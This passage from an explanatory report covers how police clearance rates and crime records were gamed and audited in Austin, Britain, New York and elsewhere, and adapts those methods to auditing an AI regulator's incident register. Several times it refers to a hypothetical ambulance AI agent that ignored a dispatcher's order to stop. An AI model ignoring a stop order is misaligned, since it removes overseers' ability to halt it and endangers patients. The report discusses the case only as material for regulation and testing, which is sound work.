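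The Texas Department of Public Safety then tested that explanation by auditing 95 rapes that Austin's police had cleared by exception in three months of 2017. ProPublica's *Austin Police Department misclassified cleared rape cases orders deeper investigation after audit* reports that 30 of them did not meet the FBI's conditions, including 17 that failed at least two conditions and five that failed all four. Those five are hard to explain as a difference of opinion, because the police had not identified a suspect, did not know where to find one, had too little evidence and faced no outside obstacle to an arrest. But ProPublica's *Audit finds Austin Texas improperly cleared rapes* reports that the auditors chose those months because they contained many clearances, so the error rate may not hold for the whole year.

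An internal review had already found that about a quarter of the cases were improperly classified, yet the department told reporters that it had found nothing wrong. Manley later said that his staff had not understood what the result meant. He may be right, in which case the cause was a lack of skill rather than gaming, but the council had still received a flattering figure.

The city then paid the Police Executive Research Forum, a research group, for a larger study of about 1,430 of the 4,700 sexual assaults reported from 2012 to 2020. KUT's *APD has improved response to sexual assault cases but there's more work* (2022) reports that police had applied exceptional clearance to about 25 per cent of cases, though it was applicable in only about 9 per cent. If both percentages refer to all the cases in the sample, nearly two-thirds of the exceptional clearances were wrong, about twice the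 share the state auditors found. The forum and the auditors looked at different years and may have judged the evidence differently.

The researchers also found that in about half of the cases, detectives never contacted victims and witnesses. This weakens the argument that uncooperative victims explain the figures, because a victim's refusal is outside the control of the police only if somebody has seriously tried to speak to the victim.

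Austin retrained its detectives and introduced a computer system that requires them to answer four questions, one for each FBI condition, before clearing a case by exception. The City of Austin's *Austin Police Department has taken 'meaningful steps toward improvement', report says* quotes the researchers' finding that none of the 2019 or 2020 cases they reviewed had been wrongly cleared in this way. The questions probably helped, although detectives also knew by then that outsiders were reading their files. Jackson puts Austin's rape clearance rate for the year to February 2026 at about 27 per cent, roughly half the 2016 figure. A reader unaware of the audits might conclude that the city's detectives had become much worse at their job.

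### Removing cases from the total

The FBI lets police subtract unfounded reports from their crime totals. This makes sense when, for example, the owner of a car reported stolen had forgotten where they parked it. But the rule also lets police remove cases they have barely investigated, and the rise in rape reports classified as unfounded after cities adopted Compstat suggests that some did so.

*How to Lie with Rape Statistics* (Yung, 2014) tried to estimate how many rape complaints were missing from official counts across the United States. Journalists had already exposed undercounting in Baltimore, New Orleans, Philadelphia and St. Louis, where police had labelled complaints unfounded after little or no investigation, recorded them as something less serious, or written no report. In New Orleans, officers used the code "Signal 21" to mark more than half of rape complaints as non-criminal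 matters. St. Louis detectives pressed hesitant victims to sign a form that released the police from investigating.

Yung looked for other departments whose figures resembled those of the four cities, using murder as a baseline because murders are hard for police to hide and murder rates correlate closely with rape rates. After removing national trends, Yung identified departments whose rape figures were far out of line with their murder figures. Of 210 departments each serving at least 100,000 people, 46 were outliers in at least a third of the years from 1995 to 2012. Yung then replaced the suspicious figures with estimates based on murder rates, and concluded that between 796,213 and 1,145,309 rape complaints were missing from the national record.

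The method flagged the four exposed cities in all 72 of their annual reports, which suggests that it can recognise severe undercounting. It also flagged six other cities that were already under suspicion in 92 of 108 reports, but these results don't show how often it would wrongly flag an honest department. A city where victims distrust the police may receive few rape complaints for every murder, so its figures could look manipulated even if officers recorded every complaint. The national total depends even more on the assumption that rape rates track murder rates, so it is much less reliable than the finding that some departments' figures are implausible.

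Better reporting systems can also hide removed cases. The FBI's newer system separates exceptional clearances from arrests and requires a reason for each exception, but in 2018 it had no field for reports removed as unfounded. It therefore showed zero unfounded rapes in 2016 for Prince William County, Virginia, whose own records labelled nearly 40 per cent of rape cases as unfounded. When the county's police reviewed 39 unfounded cases from the following year, they found they had misclassified more than a tenth. ProPublica's *FBI moves to fix critical flaw in its crime reporting system* reports that FBI officials promised in December 2018 to hurry a correction. To check a clearance rate, an auditor needs the number of cases removed as well as the number cleared.

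### Asking prisoners to admit to more crimes

British police had another way to raise their clear-up rate. Detectives visited convicted offenders in prison and asked whether they had committed other crimes. If a burglar admitted to 30 more burglaries, the force could mark all 30 as cleared, usually without a further prosecution.

A truthful confession tells a victim who broke in, stops detectives from looking for someone else, and may reveal how a burglar chooses houses. The FBI's rules similarly allow one arrest to clear several crimes. But almost nobody has a reason to challenge a false confession. A prisoner who expects no extra punishment loses little by agreeing to one, the detective gains a clearance, and no court examines the evidence.

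Hansard's *Crimes write off scheme*, a minister's written answer in Parliament, estimates that about 200,000 of the 1.2 million clear-ups in England and Wales in 1987 followed prison visits. Without them, the overall clear-up rate would have been between 27 and 28 per cent instead of 33 per cent. On Merseyside, prison visits accounted for 59 per cent of the offences that the force cleared up in 1986, according to an answer in Hansard (1987). The minister added that the chief inspector of constabulary was satisfied that the force had followed his guidelines.

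Hansard (1992) records that Northumbria police cleared up 77,000 offences in 1990, 29.4 per cent of them through interviews with convicted offenders in custody. The interviews took the equivalent of 40 full-time officers, so each post produced about 570 clearances a year. Few detectives could match that by investigating new burglaries. The force stopped the practice in December 1991.

Kent's police faced accusations about such figures twice. In 1986, a constable alleged malpractice in the county's clear-up statistics, and Hansard (1986) records that a Metropolitan Police commander was investigating. In November 2012, police arrested five Kent officers in an inquiry into whether detectives had persuaded offenders to confess to crimes they had not committed. KentOnline reports that prosecutors found no case to answer, and that the force cleared one officer and, in January 2014, dismissed the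 other four for gross misconduct. All four denied wrongdoing and appealed.

After the arrests, the county's elected police commissioner asked the national police inspectorate to examine the force's figures. HMIC's *Kent Police needs to do more before the public can be confident* (2013) describes an "institutional bias" towards chasing numerical targets for solving crime. Some officers had concentrated on the kinds of crime that were quickest to clear, sometimes instead of more harmful ones. The inspectors said this went against the spirit of the national counting rules without breaking them. They found no corruption in how the force recorded crime, so the inspection is stronger evidence that targets distorted detectives' priorities than that detectives invented confessions.

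### Settled complaints at Ireland's data regulator

Regulators close cases by agreement much more often than police do. Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, for example, lets the country's Data Protection Commission try to arrange an "amicable resolution" between the complainant and the company. If they reach one, the law treats the complaint as withdrawn, and the case ends without a finding on whether the company broke the law. The commission is the lead regulator for many complaints from other EU countries because Meta, Google, TikTok and other technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin.

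The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2023 that the commission had concluded 83 per cent of cross-border complaints through amicable resolution. It argued that this conflicted with European guidelines when the company was a repeat offender or the problem was likely to affect many people.

The commission argues in its defence that settlement serves the complainant. Many complainants want a copy of their data or the deletion of an old account, and they can get it sooner through a settlement than through a formal decision. The commission can also open its own inquiry into a wider problem, and it has imposed some of Europe's largest privacy fines. It fined Meta €1.2 billion in the same month as the council's report, although only after other European regulators had overruled its view that no fine was needed.

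Both arguments can be right, because the 83 per cent covers different kinds of complaint. If a company ignored one person's request by mistake and then answered it, little remains to investigate. But settling with one complainant leaves the fault in place if the company's software ignores every request written in Polish. A more useful figure would be the number of settled complaints followed by another complaint about the same fault at the same company.

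Settlement also resembles exceptional clearance in that the regulator closes the case because of someone else's decision, and how hard the regulator works on the case can influence that decision. For example, a complainant who has waited two years may accept an offer that would have seemed poor after two months.

### What would count as closing an AI case

None of the figures from the European, British and American AI bodies described earlier is a count of closed cases, so there is no AI clearance rate to examine yet. But the Irish commission has already ended one AI dispute on the basis of a company's promise. In August 2024 it went to court to stop X, the social media company, from training its chatbot, Grok, on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected over about three months, and the commission ended the case in September, when X made that commitment permanent.

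In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used such posts to train Grok. A table of closed cases for 2024 could therefore have included the dispute while the main legal question was still open. The inquiry doesn't show that X broke its commitment, and the commission may still have been right to accept it, because a binding commitment can stop a harm faster than an inquiry can.

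An AI regulator could close a case at several points. In the hypothetical case of the ambulance agent that ignored a dispatcher's order to stop, the regulator might close the case when the developer promises to correct the fault, before anything has changed for patients.

The regulator might instead wait for a corrected version, which is better evidence. But a patch may work only in the situation the developer had in mind, and some ambulance services may keep using the old version. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall copies others have downloaded.

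A retest gives the strongest evidence that a fault has been fixed, if it is large enough. Suppose the original agent ignored one stop order in 200. If the patch did nothing, the agent would still have about a 61 per cent chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of passing a test of 100 stop orders without a mistake. With 600 orders, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Testers who want to be 95 per cent confident that a fault is rarer than one in *n* need about 3*n* trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real emergencies and differ from any examples the developer used to make the patch.

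Some cases don't need this test. If a company filed an incident report late, an official only has to confirm that the report has arrived and is complete. If a person asked for their data, proof that the company delivered it is enough.

### A definition an auditor could check

Austin's four questions suggest a practical form for the rule. An AI regulator could let its staff mark a case as *resolved* only when the file contains all of the following:

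- the original report of the harm or breach, with the products and versions involved;
- evidence that the remedy has reached every version still in use, or a list of those it cannot reach;
- a passed test or document check, with a pass mark that the regulator set before it saw the result, carried out by someone who neither works for the company nor handled the case;
- a later check, on a date fixed in advance, that found no recurrence.

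A case in which the regulator investigated and found no breach would have its own label. Every other closed case would be labelled *closed without resolution*, with a reason such as an untested settlement, a complainant who stopped replying, or a transfer to another authority. If one remedy ends many complaints, each file would have to show that the remedy covers that complaint. All cases, including those the regulator rejected, would stay in the total for the year they arrived.

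Suppose an agency receives 100 complaints in a year. It settles 40 without checking the result, rejects 20 as outside its powers, finds no breach in 10, confirms a remedy in 15 and is still working on the other 15. It could accurately report closing 85 per cent of its cases. Under this definition, it would instead report 15 resolved, 10 with no breach, 60 closed without resolution and 15 open. An auditor could check each number against the case files.

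## Checking a sample of records against what was reported

An auditor can compare a regulator's totals with its case files, but those files contain only the reports that officials kept. Police inspectors in England and Wales start with the phone calls and online messages in which people first reported what had happened to them. They decide which crimes the police should have recorded, then check whether they did. Auditors call this re-performance, because an outsider repeats the official's judgement on the same case and compares the two answers.

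### How inspectors audit a police force

HMIC, which examined Kent's clear-up figures in 2013, is now His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS). It began its crime data integrity inspections in January 2014 because it worried that performance targets were affecting how police recorded crime. HMICFRS's *How effectively do the police record crime?*, published in August 2025, brings together the results so far.

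Each force hands over all its records of crime-related incidents from the three months before the audit. These are logs of calls and online reports from the public, so they exist even if no officer recorded a crime. The force also hands over its domestic abuse incidents, including those it did not treat as crimes. Inspectors then draw a random sample. Between 2021 and 2025 they sampled 19,414 records from the 43 forces, about 450 per force.

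The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, explains that the inspectors sample violence, sexual offences and other crimes separately. Sexual offences are a small share of all crime, so a simple random sample might contain too few of them to judge. The inspectors then weight the three results to produce a rate for all crime. They leave out fraud, which one force records for the whole country.

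The auditors listen to the calls, read the other records and apply the national recording rules. Police must record a crime once the person taking the report is satisfied that one more likely than not took place. In one case, a woman told police that she was getting frightening messages from someone who had already assaulted her. The auditors judged this to be harassment, but the force had recorded no crime.

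The comparison gives the force's recording rate. An officer cannot raise it by writing a persuasive crime report, because the auditors go back to what the caller said. They also count crimes that the force recorded unnecessarily, such as accidental damage entered as criminal damage, and measure how long the force took to record the rest.

Finally, HMICFRS grades each force on a five-point scale from outstanding to inadequate, based on delays and supervision as well as the rate. In the 2021–25 audits, four forces were first graded inadequate. Inspectors returned to all four and found improvements, but audited one too late to give it a new grade. The final grades for the other 42 forces, including the three that were regraded, were nine outstanding, 16 good, 11 adequate and six requires improvement.

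### What the inspectors found

| Audit round | All crime recorded | Violent crime recorded | Sexual offences recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 80.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| 2016–20 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 93.6% |
| 2021–22 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 96.2% |
| 2023–25 | 94.8% | 93.6% | 95.9% |

In 2014, police failed to record about one in five of the crimes reported to them, and one in three violent crimes. By 2023–25 they failed to record about one in 20. Forces still differed widely, and HMICFRS reports that they recorded between 86.4 and 98.1 per cent of reported crimes in the 2021–25 audits. The bottom of that range probably reflects the repeat audits, because the Office for Statistics Regulation lists lower first results for Devon and Cornwall (84.0 per cent), Sussex (85.6 per cent) and Gloucestershire (86.0 per cent), all of which inspectors had graded inadequate.

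The worst result came from a separate check on incidents that police had closed as "antisocial behaviour personal", a label for nuisance aimed at a particular person or group. Inspectors examined 2,242 of these incidents and found 777 crimes that police should have recorded, of which they had recorded 403 (51.9 per cent). Half of the unrecorded crimes were harassment. In one case, young people threw eggs at the house of a man with learning disabilities and banged on his windows, and he told police that he was afraid to go out.

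An officer who closes a harassment report as antisocial behaviour keeps it out of the crime figures, so the label would suit a force that wanted to hide crime. But some forces also used the label for an accidental call from a phone in someone's pocket and for a broken-down car in a lay-by. Neither mistake makes crime look lower, which suggests that many staff did not understand the label. The audits measure how often the police are wrong, but inspectors need other evidence to find out why. They had such evidence in West Yorkshire in 2014, when they found that local performance targets were affecting decisions to record crimes.

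The audits can also show whether police downgraded an incident or failed to record it. Police should have recorded 1,892 of the incidents in the 2021–25 audits as rape, but failed to do so for 132. They recorded nothing for 42 of these, filed 64 under a code meant for unconfirmed reports, and recorded 26 as a different crime.

### How much of the improvement came from the audits

The recording rules changed during these years, so the first and last rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The most important change, in May 2023, concerned harassment, stalking and controlling behaviour. Suppose a woman reports that her former partner is stalking her and has smashed her window. Under the earlier rules, a force might have had to record two crimes, and would then have scored 50 per cent for that call if it recorded only the stalking. Since the change, the force has to record only the stalking,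 so the same record would score 100 per cent.

The 2023 rule change cannot explain most of the improvement, because about 12 of the 14 percentage points came before it. This is true whether we use the Office for Statistics Regulation's figure of 92.4 per cent by the end of the 2021–22 round or HMICFRS's later, slightly higher figure. HMICFRS acknowledges that changes to the rules since 2014 contributed to the improvement, and a national programme on rape investigations also made forces pay more attention to recording sexual offences.

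Nobody can isolate the effect of the audits, because inspectors visited every force, leaving none for comparison. But several forces improved sharply after failing an inspection. Inspectors found in 2020 that police in Greater Manchester were recording only 77.7 per cent of crimes, and in the next round they found 90.6 per cent. A force with an unusually bad result tends to do better next time by chance alone, but chance rarely produces a 13-point rise. All nine forces that the Office for Statistics Regulation spoke to said the inspections had been instrumental in improving their recording. Some had overhauled their procedures, and one described a "sterile corridor" between the staff who record crime and those who monitor performance.

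A force's crime recording can get worse after a good audit. Sussex recorded 94.6 per cent of crimes in 2016 and 85.6 per cent in the 2021–22 round, and Devon and Cornwall fell from 93.4 per cent in 2017 to 84.0. An audit covers only three months, and each force has had one roughly every three to five years, so a decline can go unnoticed for a long time. For 2025–27, HMICFRS plans narrower audits of incidents that involve vulnerable victims or known weaknesses, with a full audit only where it becomes concerned about a force. This concentrates effort on the worst problems but may make a decline in ordinary recording harder to notice.

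The audits also give police forces a new score, which they can improve by recording too much. Auditors checked 16,257 recorded crimes and found that 379 (2.3 per cent) should not have been recorded. In some forces the share reached 5 per cent. HMICFRS found that over-recording often happened in forces that were trying hard to raise their standards, where staff recorded some crimes just in case. If the inspectors counted only missing crimes, a force could get a perfect score by recording every call as a crime.

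### Estimating the crimes that are still missing

Police in England and Wales recorded 5,309,536 crimes in the year to March 2025. HMICFRS uses its two error rates to estimate how many they missed:

- Crimes correctly recorded: 5,309,536 × (1 − 0.023) ≈ 5,187,000
- Crimes that police should have recorded: 5,187,000 ÷ 0.948 ≈ 5,472,000
- Crimes missing from the records: 5,472,000 − 5,187,000 ≈ 285,000

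The second line divides by 0.948 because the recording rate is a share of all the crimes police should have recorded, including the missing ones. Taking 5.2 per cent of the official total would give only about 276,000.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so although police missed 285,000 crimes, the official total is about 162,000, or 3 per cent, too low. That may be accurate enough for studying national trends, but it does not help a victim whose case police did not record.

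A small error in the recording rate makes a large difference to the estimate. The margin of error for the 2021–22 round was 0.3 points. If the margin is the same here, the number of missing crimes could be between about 267,000 and 302,000. These figures exclude crimes that victims never reported to the police.

### How many cases an auditor needs

The margin of error for a simple random sample is:

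margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the recording rate and n is the number of crimes in the sample that police should have recorded. The factor 1.96 gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, which means that if auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true rate. Rearranging the formula gives the number of cases needed:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

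The formula gives 3.84 × 0.0493 ÷ 0.0004, or about 470 cases, for a rate of 94.8 per cent and a margin of two percentage points. Halving the margin to one point requires four times as many, about 1,900. A force that records 80.5 per cent of crimes needs about 1,500 cases for the two-point margin, because results vary more when failures are common. Auditors also have to pull more records than the formula gives, since some calls do not describe a crime.

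An auditor needs these margins to tell whether a force has improved. London's Metropolitan Police rose from 89.5 per cent, with a margin of 1.6 points, to 91.7 per cent, with a margin of 2.4. The margin for the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, which here is 2.9 points. The rise was only 2.2 points, so it could be chance.

The Office for Statistics Regulation uses a stricter test and accepts a change as real only if the two intervals do not overlap. By that test, Gloucestershire's rise from 81.6 per cent (±1.9) to 86.0 per cent (±2.8) does not count as real. But the rise was 4.4 percentage points and the margin of error for the difference is 3.4, so the force probably did improve, though it was still recording too little.

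### New York's internal audits

The New York City Police Department audits its own crime reports, and in 2006 its system looked thorough. Smith and Purtell reported that its Quality Assurance Division sampled every precinct twice a year, across all types of crime. According to The New York Sun's *City Police Crime Statistics Trustworthy, Researchers Say*, the auditors arrived unannounced, pulled 300 complaints and compared officers' handwritten reports with the official records. They phoned every fifth complainant to confirm the facts and took an extra-large sample of reclassified reports. They also traced some radio calls to check whether officers had written a report. A second team, the Data Integrity Unit, checked offence labels against the narratives and read every rape report.

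The samples of 300 reports were big enough to be useful, since with an accuracy of about 95 per cent the margin of error for one precinct is roughly 2.5 points. The error rate the auditors found fell from 4.4 per cent in 2000 to 1.8 per cent in 2004. None of the eight other large forces that Smith and Purtell surveyed had comparable checks. New York's state comptroller also endorsed the figures in 2000. The comptroller's auditors chose 25 precincts at random but stopped after 17 because they had found no significant misreporting.

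But Smith and Purtell's own figures also support a less favourable interpretation. From 1999, auditors reviewed 233,537 reports, raising the category in 4,608 and lowering it in 972. Smith and Purtell took this ratio of nearly five to one as a sign that the department was not trying to understate crime. It does show that the auditors were willing to make the figures look worse, but it also means that precincts' category errors usually made crimes look less serious. Honest mistakes would normally be more evenly divided, although the auditors' strict definitions and their focus on reclassified reports could explain part of the imbalance.

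Smith and Purtell also pointed out that grand larcenies (thefts of more than $1,000) had remained a steady share of all larcenies. If officers had been undervaluing stolen goods, that share should have fallen. But a theft that police record as lost property drops out of both counts, so it hardly affects the share. The Village Voice's *Something's Missing* reported that lost-property reports in the city rose by 44 per cent between 1997 and 2004. The rise doesn't prove manipulation, since New Yorkers may have been losing more phones, but a test based only on larcenies could not have detected thefts recorded as lost property.

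### What the 2013 committee found

In January 2011, NYPD Commissioner Raymond Kelly appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the audit system, after surveys of retired officers and a whistleblower's recordings had drawn attention to the downgrading of crimes. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) notes that the committee's July 2013 report called the audit programme "robust" and "professional", but the committee also found large gaps.

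The auditors mostly looked for honest mistakes. According to the New York Times account reproduced in *Report Finds NYPD Crime Statistics Are Easily Manipulated* (2013), there were few controls to stop an officer from refusing to write a report, or a supervisor from altering one before it was entered in the computer. In one case, a desk officer had crossed out the values of stolen items to bring the total below $1,000. In another, the police had filed a lost-property report for someone who lost belongings while being attacked by several people.

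The department also failed to use all of its own findings. Morganteen, a journalist at The New York World, explains that its annual crime totals did not account for errors in minor categories, where downgraded crimes end up. The committee applied the auditors' error rates to those categories and estimated that more than 2,000 grand larcenies were missing from the 2009 figures.

A low error rate can hide a gap of that size because minor crimes are so common. In 2004, New York's police recorded 85,369 petty larcenies and 48,763 grand larcenies. If just 2 per cent of the petty larcenies had really been grand larcenies, the grand larceny count would have been missing about 1,700 thefts, or 3.5 per cent of the number recorded.

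The committee also estimated that the police had left out 619 felony assaults in 2009, from a total of more than 16,000, and 782 in 2010. With its corrections, robbery rose by 5.4 per cent from 2009 to 2010 instead of 4.8, and grand larceny fell by 2.9 per cent instead of 3.6. No trend changed direction, which fits the view that crime in New York really fell but that manipulation exaggerated the fall.

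The committee also raised doubts about supervisors, because "egregious" errors kept recurring in certain precincts even though supervisors were supposed to check every report. Eterno and colleagues quote its comment that this could suggest that supervisors were not reviewing the reports properly or, "in the worst light", were "complicit in the downgrading". The committee did not say which explanation was right. The department had promised to retrain the officers responsible for the worst errors, but Morganteen reports that it had no way of tracking whether this happened.

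The officers and commanders the committee interviewed denied feeling any pressure from superiors to manipulate reports, but they came from only four precincts, which the police department had picked. The committee could not compel anyone to give evidence. It examined the audit system without rereading the crime reports, so its estimates depend on the department's own audits.

New York's audits are still internal. *Crime is mostly down in NYC* (Lane, 2026) reports that the police department announced a 3.4 per cent fall in major crime for the second quarter of 2025, but that the fall shrank to 0.5 per cent after the department's audits. A retired deputy inspector examined 95 monthly reports from 2018 to 2025 and found that the department had later revised every one of them upwards, by an average of 2.7 per cent.

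The police call such revisions routine and warn readers that early figures are preliminary. Some causes are innocent. For example, a victim's late report could raise an earlier month's total. But a shooting victim's later death, one of the examples the police and outside experts give, doesn't change the total, because it only moves a case from assault to murder and both are major crimes. The revisions show that New York's auditors do find errors, but often months after the mayor and commissioner have celebrated the first figures at a press conference.

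### Crimes that leave no file

Silverman and Eterno note that the whistleblower Adrian Schoolcraft recorded a New York supervisor in 2009 telling officers to take no report from robbery victims who would not go back to see the detectives. An auditor who checked 300 complaints from that precinct, or phoned every fifth complainant, would miss any robbery left out this way because neither the crime nor the victim would be in the records. Only New York's check on radio calls could have found such a case, and only if the victim had phoned for help.

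Suppose victims report 1,000 robberies, and officers file 800 of them and record the correct offence on 784 of those. An auditor who starts from the filed reports will find that 98 per cent are correct, while one who starts from the victims' calls will find that police correctly recorded 78.4 per cent of the robberies, because the calls include the 200 robberies that officers never filed.

For this reason, rates from different audits may not be comparable. In 2014, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Crime Stats Audit* found that the city's police had misclassified 3.1 per cent of assault-related incidents. The auditors compared each report's narrative with its label but did not try to verify the report itself, so they could not have found an assault that an officer had failed to write up or had described falsely. Chicago's records may therefore not have been more accurate than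 those in England and Wales, even though 5.2 per cent of crimes were missing there.

| Starting point | What an auditor can find | What the auditor will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filed report | A label that does not fit the narrative | False narratives and crimes with no report |
| Phone call to the complainant | A narrative that leaves out or changes the facts | People whose complaint nobody filed |
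| Log of calls and messages | Reports that never became a crime record | Conversations that nobody logged |

Washington's police rejected a comparison of emergency calls with crime reports, the check most likely to reveal crimes for which no report was filed. Even a call log is incomplete, since a victim may speak to an officer in the street or reach an operator who writes nothing down. Test calls can find some of these failures because the auditor knows what the caller reported. State auditors made such calls about hiring software to New York City's hotline.

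### Auditing an AI incident register

No AI regulator is known to have been audited this way, so the table adapts each step of the police method.

| Step | Police in England and Wales | AI incident register |
|---|---|---|
| List what people reported | Calls and online reports from three months | Every message through every channel, including reports that officials rejected, merged or passed to another authority |
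| Draw a sample | Random, with separate groups of offences | Random, with extra cases from rejected and reclassified reports |
| Decide what the record should say | Auditors listen to the call and apply national rules | Two outside reviewers read the original report and apply the legal definition |
| Compare | Missing, wrong and unnecessary crime records | Missing, downgraded and overstated incidents |
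| Estimate | Weighted recording rate with a margin of error | The same, adjusted for a small register |
| Grade and return | Five grades, and a new audit for forces that fail | A published rate and grade, and a new audit on a date fixed in advance |

The regulator's software would have to log each message as it arrives, before an official decides whether it counts as an incident. Otherwise the auditors would start from filed records, as in New York. The auditors should also draw the sample themselves. For its check on crimes against vulnerable people, HMICFRS asked each force to provide 25 records involving adults and 25 involving children. A force that selected its own records could send its best work.

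An auditor can sample fewer cases from a small register. If the auditor would sample n cases from a very large register, the sample from a register of N reports should be n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) ÷ N). For example, if n is 470, the auditor would need about 320 cases from a register of 1,000 reports, or about 140 from a register of 200.

If most reports to an AI regulator turn out to be minor, the number of serious incidents in the audit sample matters more than the sample's total size. Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 reports and accepts 100 as serious incidents. Auditors read all 100 and agree with 95. They also read 300 of the other 900 and find six that the regulator should have accepted, which suggests about 18 in all. On that estimate, the regulator classified nearly 98 per cent of reports correctly, but its recording rate for serious incidents is only 95 ÷ 113, or 84 per cent. Six cases are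 few to extrapolate from, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 76 to 94 per cent. For a register of this size, the auditors would do better to read every report.

The third step is the hardest, because AI incident laws rely on terms such as "loss of control" that leave room for disagreement. A reviewer who sees that an official has already marked a case as minor may look for reasons to agree. In a *blind reclassification*, two reviewers therefore classify the case from the original report and its evidence, without seeing the official's category or each other's answers. If they disagree, a third reviewer decides. The auditor then compares the result with the register.

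Having two outside reviewers helps to distinguish a bad decision from an unclear rule. In the hypothetical case of the ambulance agent, one reviewer might classify the incident as a loss of control and the other as a fault in the customer's software. If reviewers often disagree like this, an official who chose the milder category may have been reasonable, and the regulator should clarify the definition.

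The share of cases on which the reviewers agree can be misleading when few incidents are serious. Suppose each reviewer calls 10 out of 100 reports serious, but they choose the same report only six times. They still agree on 92 reports, because both call 86 of them minor. If they had picked their 10 at random, they would have agreed on 82 on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Here it is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

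The auditor should also count how many of the official's errors made incidents look less serious and how many made them look more serious. If both kinds were equally likely, 15 or more out of 20 errors would make incidents look less serious only about 2 per cent of the time. A result that lopsided would justify interviews and a search of the edit log, though a badly designed form could also cause it.

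Even a careful audit of this kind cannot find harms that companies never reported, because the intake log has no entry for them.

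## Comparing official counts with outside measures

An outside measure is an estimate of harm from a source the regulator does not control. It can include harms the regulator never recorded, and outsiders can often use it without reading case files. However, the outside source usually counts slightly different things, so a gap between its total and the regulator's may have nothing to do with misconduct.

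### Asking people whether they were victims

The Crime Survey for England and Wales began in 1982. Interviewers ask roughly 31,000 people aged 16 or over which crimes they suffered in the previous 12 months and whether the police came to know about each one. The Office for National Statistics divides the number of crimes that police recorded by the number that victims said the police knew about. This ratio falls if the police record fewer of the crimes that victims report, but stays roughly the same if victims report fewer crimes, because both numbers then fall.

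The Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) tracks this ratio over more than three decades. Until 1999, police recorded between five and six crimes for every ten that victims said had been reported. A national recording standard raised the figure to about nine in 2002, but by 2012–13 it had fallen to about seven. ONS has since added attempted assaults to the survey count, which lowers the ratio, but the revised series also declined between 2004 and 2013. ONS takes this decline as a sign that police were gradually complying less with the recording rules. The Police Foundation partly blames pressure to reduce crime, which gave forces a reason not to record it.

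The survey gave reason to doubt the police figures, and the inspectors' 2014 audit confirmed those doubts. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* (2024) notes that the regulator withdrew its accreditation of the figures in 2014. The survey could not have replaced the audit, because 31,000 interviews is only about 700 per police force, and few of the people interviewed will have been victims of any particular crime.

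The ratio then rose steeply, according to ONS, from 0.73 in the year to March 2015 to 1.09 two years later and 1.81 in 2023, before falling to 1.66 in 2026. A ratio above 1 does not prove that police invent crimes, because their figures include crimes against children and businesses, which the survey leaves out. The survey also misses much domestic violence, because victims may not want to describe it to an interviewer. In the year to March 2023, the face-to-face questions produced an estimate of 72,000 victims, while a private questionnaire produced an estimate of 491,000.

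To test how much these differences matter for violent crime, ONS removed domestic violence from both sources, lifted the survey's cap on repeat incidents, and added an estimate for children. The adjusted ratio was 0.51 in 2016 and 1.01 in 2020, so better recording probably explains much of the rise. Differences in coverage explain why the published ratio is now so far above one.

Those differences also pushed the ratio up before 2014, so a ratio of 0.7 probably understated how many crimes the police were failing to record. In general, a change in the ratio is more informative than its level, provided that both sources still cover the same things as before.

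### What falling response rates have done to the survey

For ten years before the pandemic, between 70 and 76 per cent of the households that interviewers approached took part in the survey. ONS reports that the rate was only 42 per cent in 2022–23. It has partly recovered, to a provisional 48 per cent in the year to March 2026 (ONS, *Crime in England and Wales QMI*, 2026).

The statistics regulator suspended the survey's accreditation in July 2022. *Accreditation of the estimates from the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (Humpherson, 2024) confirmed that the regulator would restore it in October 2024. The police figures still have no accreditation.

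ONS found that the lower response rate had done little damage to the main estimate. The smallest change in total crime that the survey could detect rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to 4.9 per cent in 2023, and respondents matched the census slightly better than before. Estimates for rarer crimes were affected more. The standard error for robbery rose from 15 to 18 per cent of the estimate, so one year's figure could be wrong by about 35 per cent in either direction. The survey is therefore too imprecise to show whether police have started to under-record robbery.

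ONS also cites research in which survey results barely changed after the first one or two attempts to reach each household. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because it compares people who answered quickly with people who answered eventually and leaves out the half of households that never answer.

### Records that hospitals and insurers keep

Hospitals and insurers record harm for their own purposes, and the police don't control how they do it. *Serious Violence in England and Wales in 2024* (Sivarajasingam, Guan and colleagues, 2025) scales up figures from 189 emergency departments, minor injury units and walk-in centres to cover the whole country. It estimates that 145,271 people needed emergency treatment for injuries from violence in 2024, 53 per cent fewer than in 2010. Police-recorded violence with injury, however, rose by 44 per cent over the ten years to September 2024.

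Someone who saw only the police figures would think England and Wales had become much more violent. Sivarajasingam and colleagues suggest that more victims now report violence to the police, while ONS emphasises better recording, and both may be true. The hospital figures have weaknesses too, because the sample covers just under half of attendances and some injured people stay at home or lie about what happened. But the researchers also say that police do not learn of at least half of the violence that ends in emergency treatment, and no audit of police records could find those cases.

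A large gap between police and hospital counts can arise even when the police have not failed. *Differences in Reporting of Violence and Deliberate Self Harm Related Injuries* (Farooq, Majeed and colleagues, 2010) compared police and hospital records in Rawalpindi, Pakistan, for the year to June 2008. The police recorded 1,016 people with intentional injuries, and the emergency department recorded 3,012. These figures include people who had harmed themselves, many of whom would have no reason to go to the police.

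The outside list can also be less complete than the official one. *Linking Data on Nonfatal Firearm Injuries in Youths to Assess Disease Burden* matched police and hospital records of children and young adults who survived shootings in Indianapolis between 2016 and 2021. The police data had 2,228 shootings and the hospital register had 1,680. Matching individual cases showed that 117 shootings in the hospital register were missing from the police data, which comparing the totals would not have revealed.

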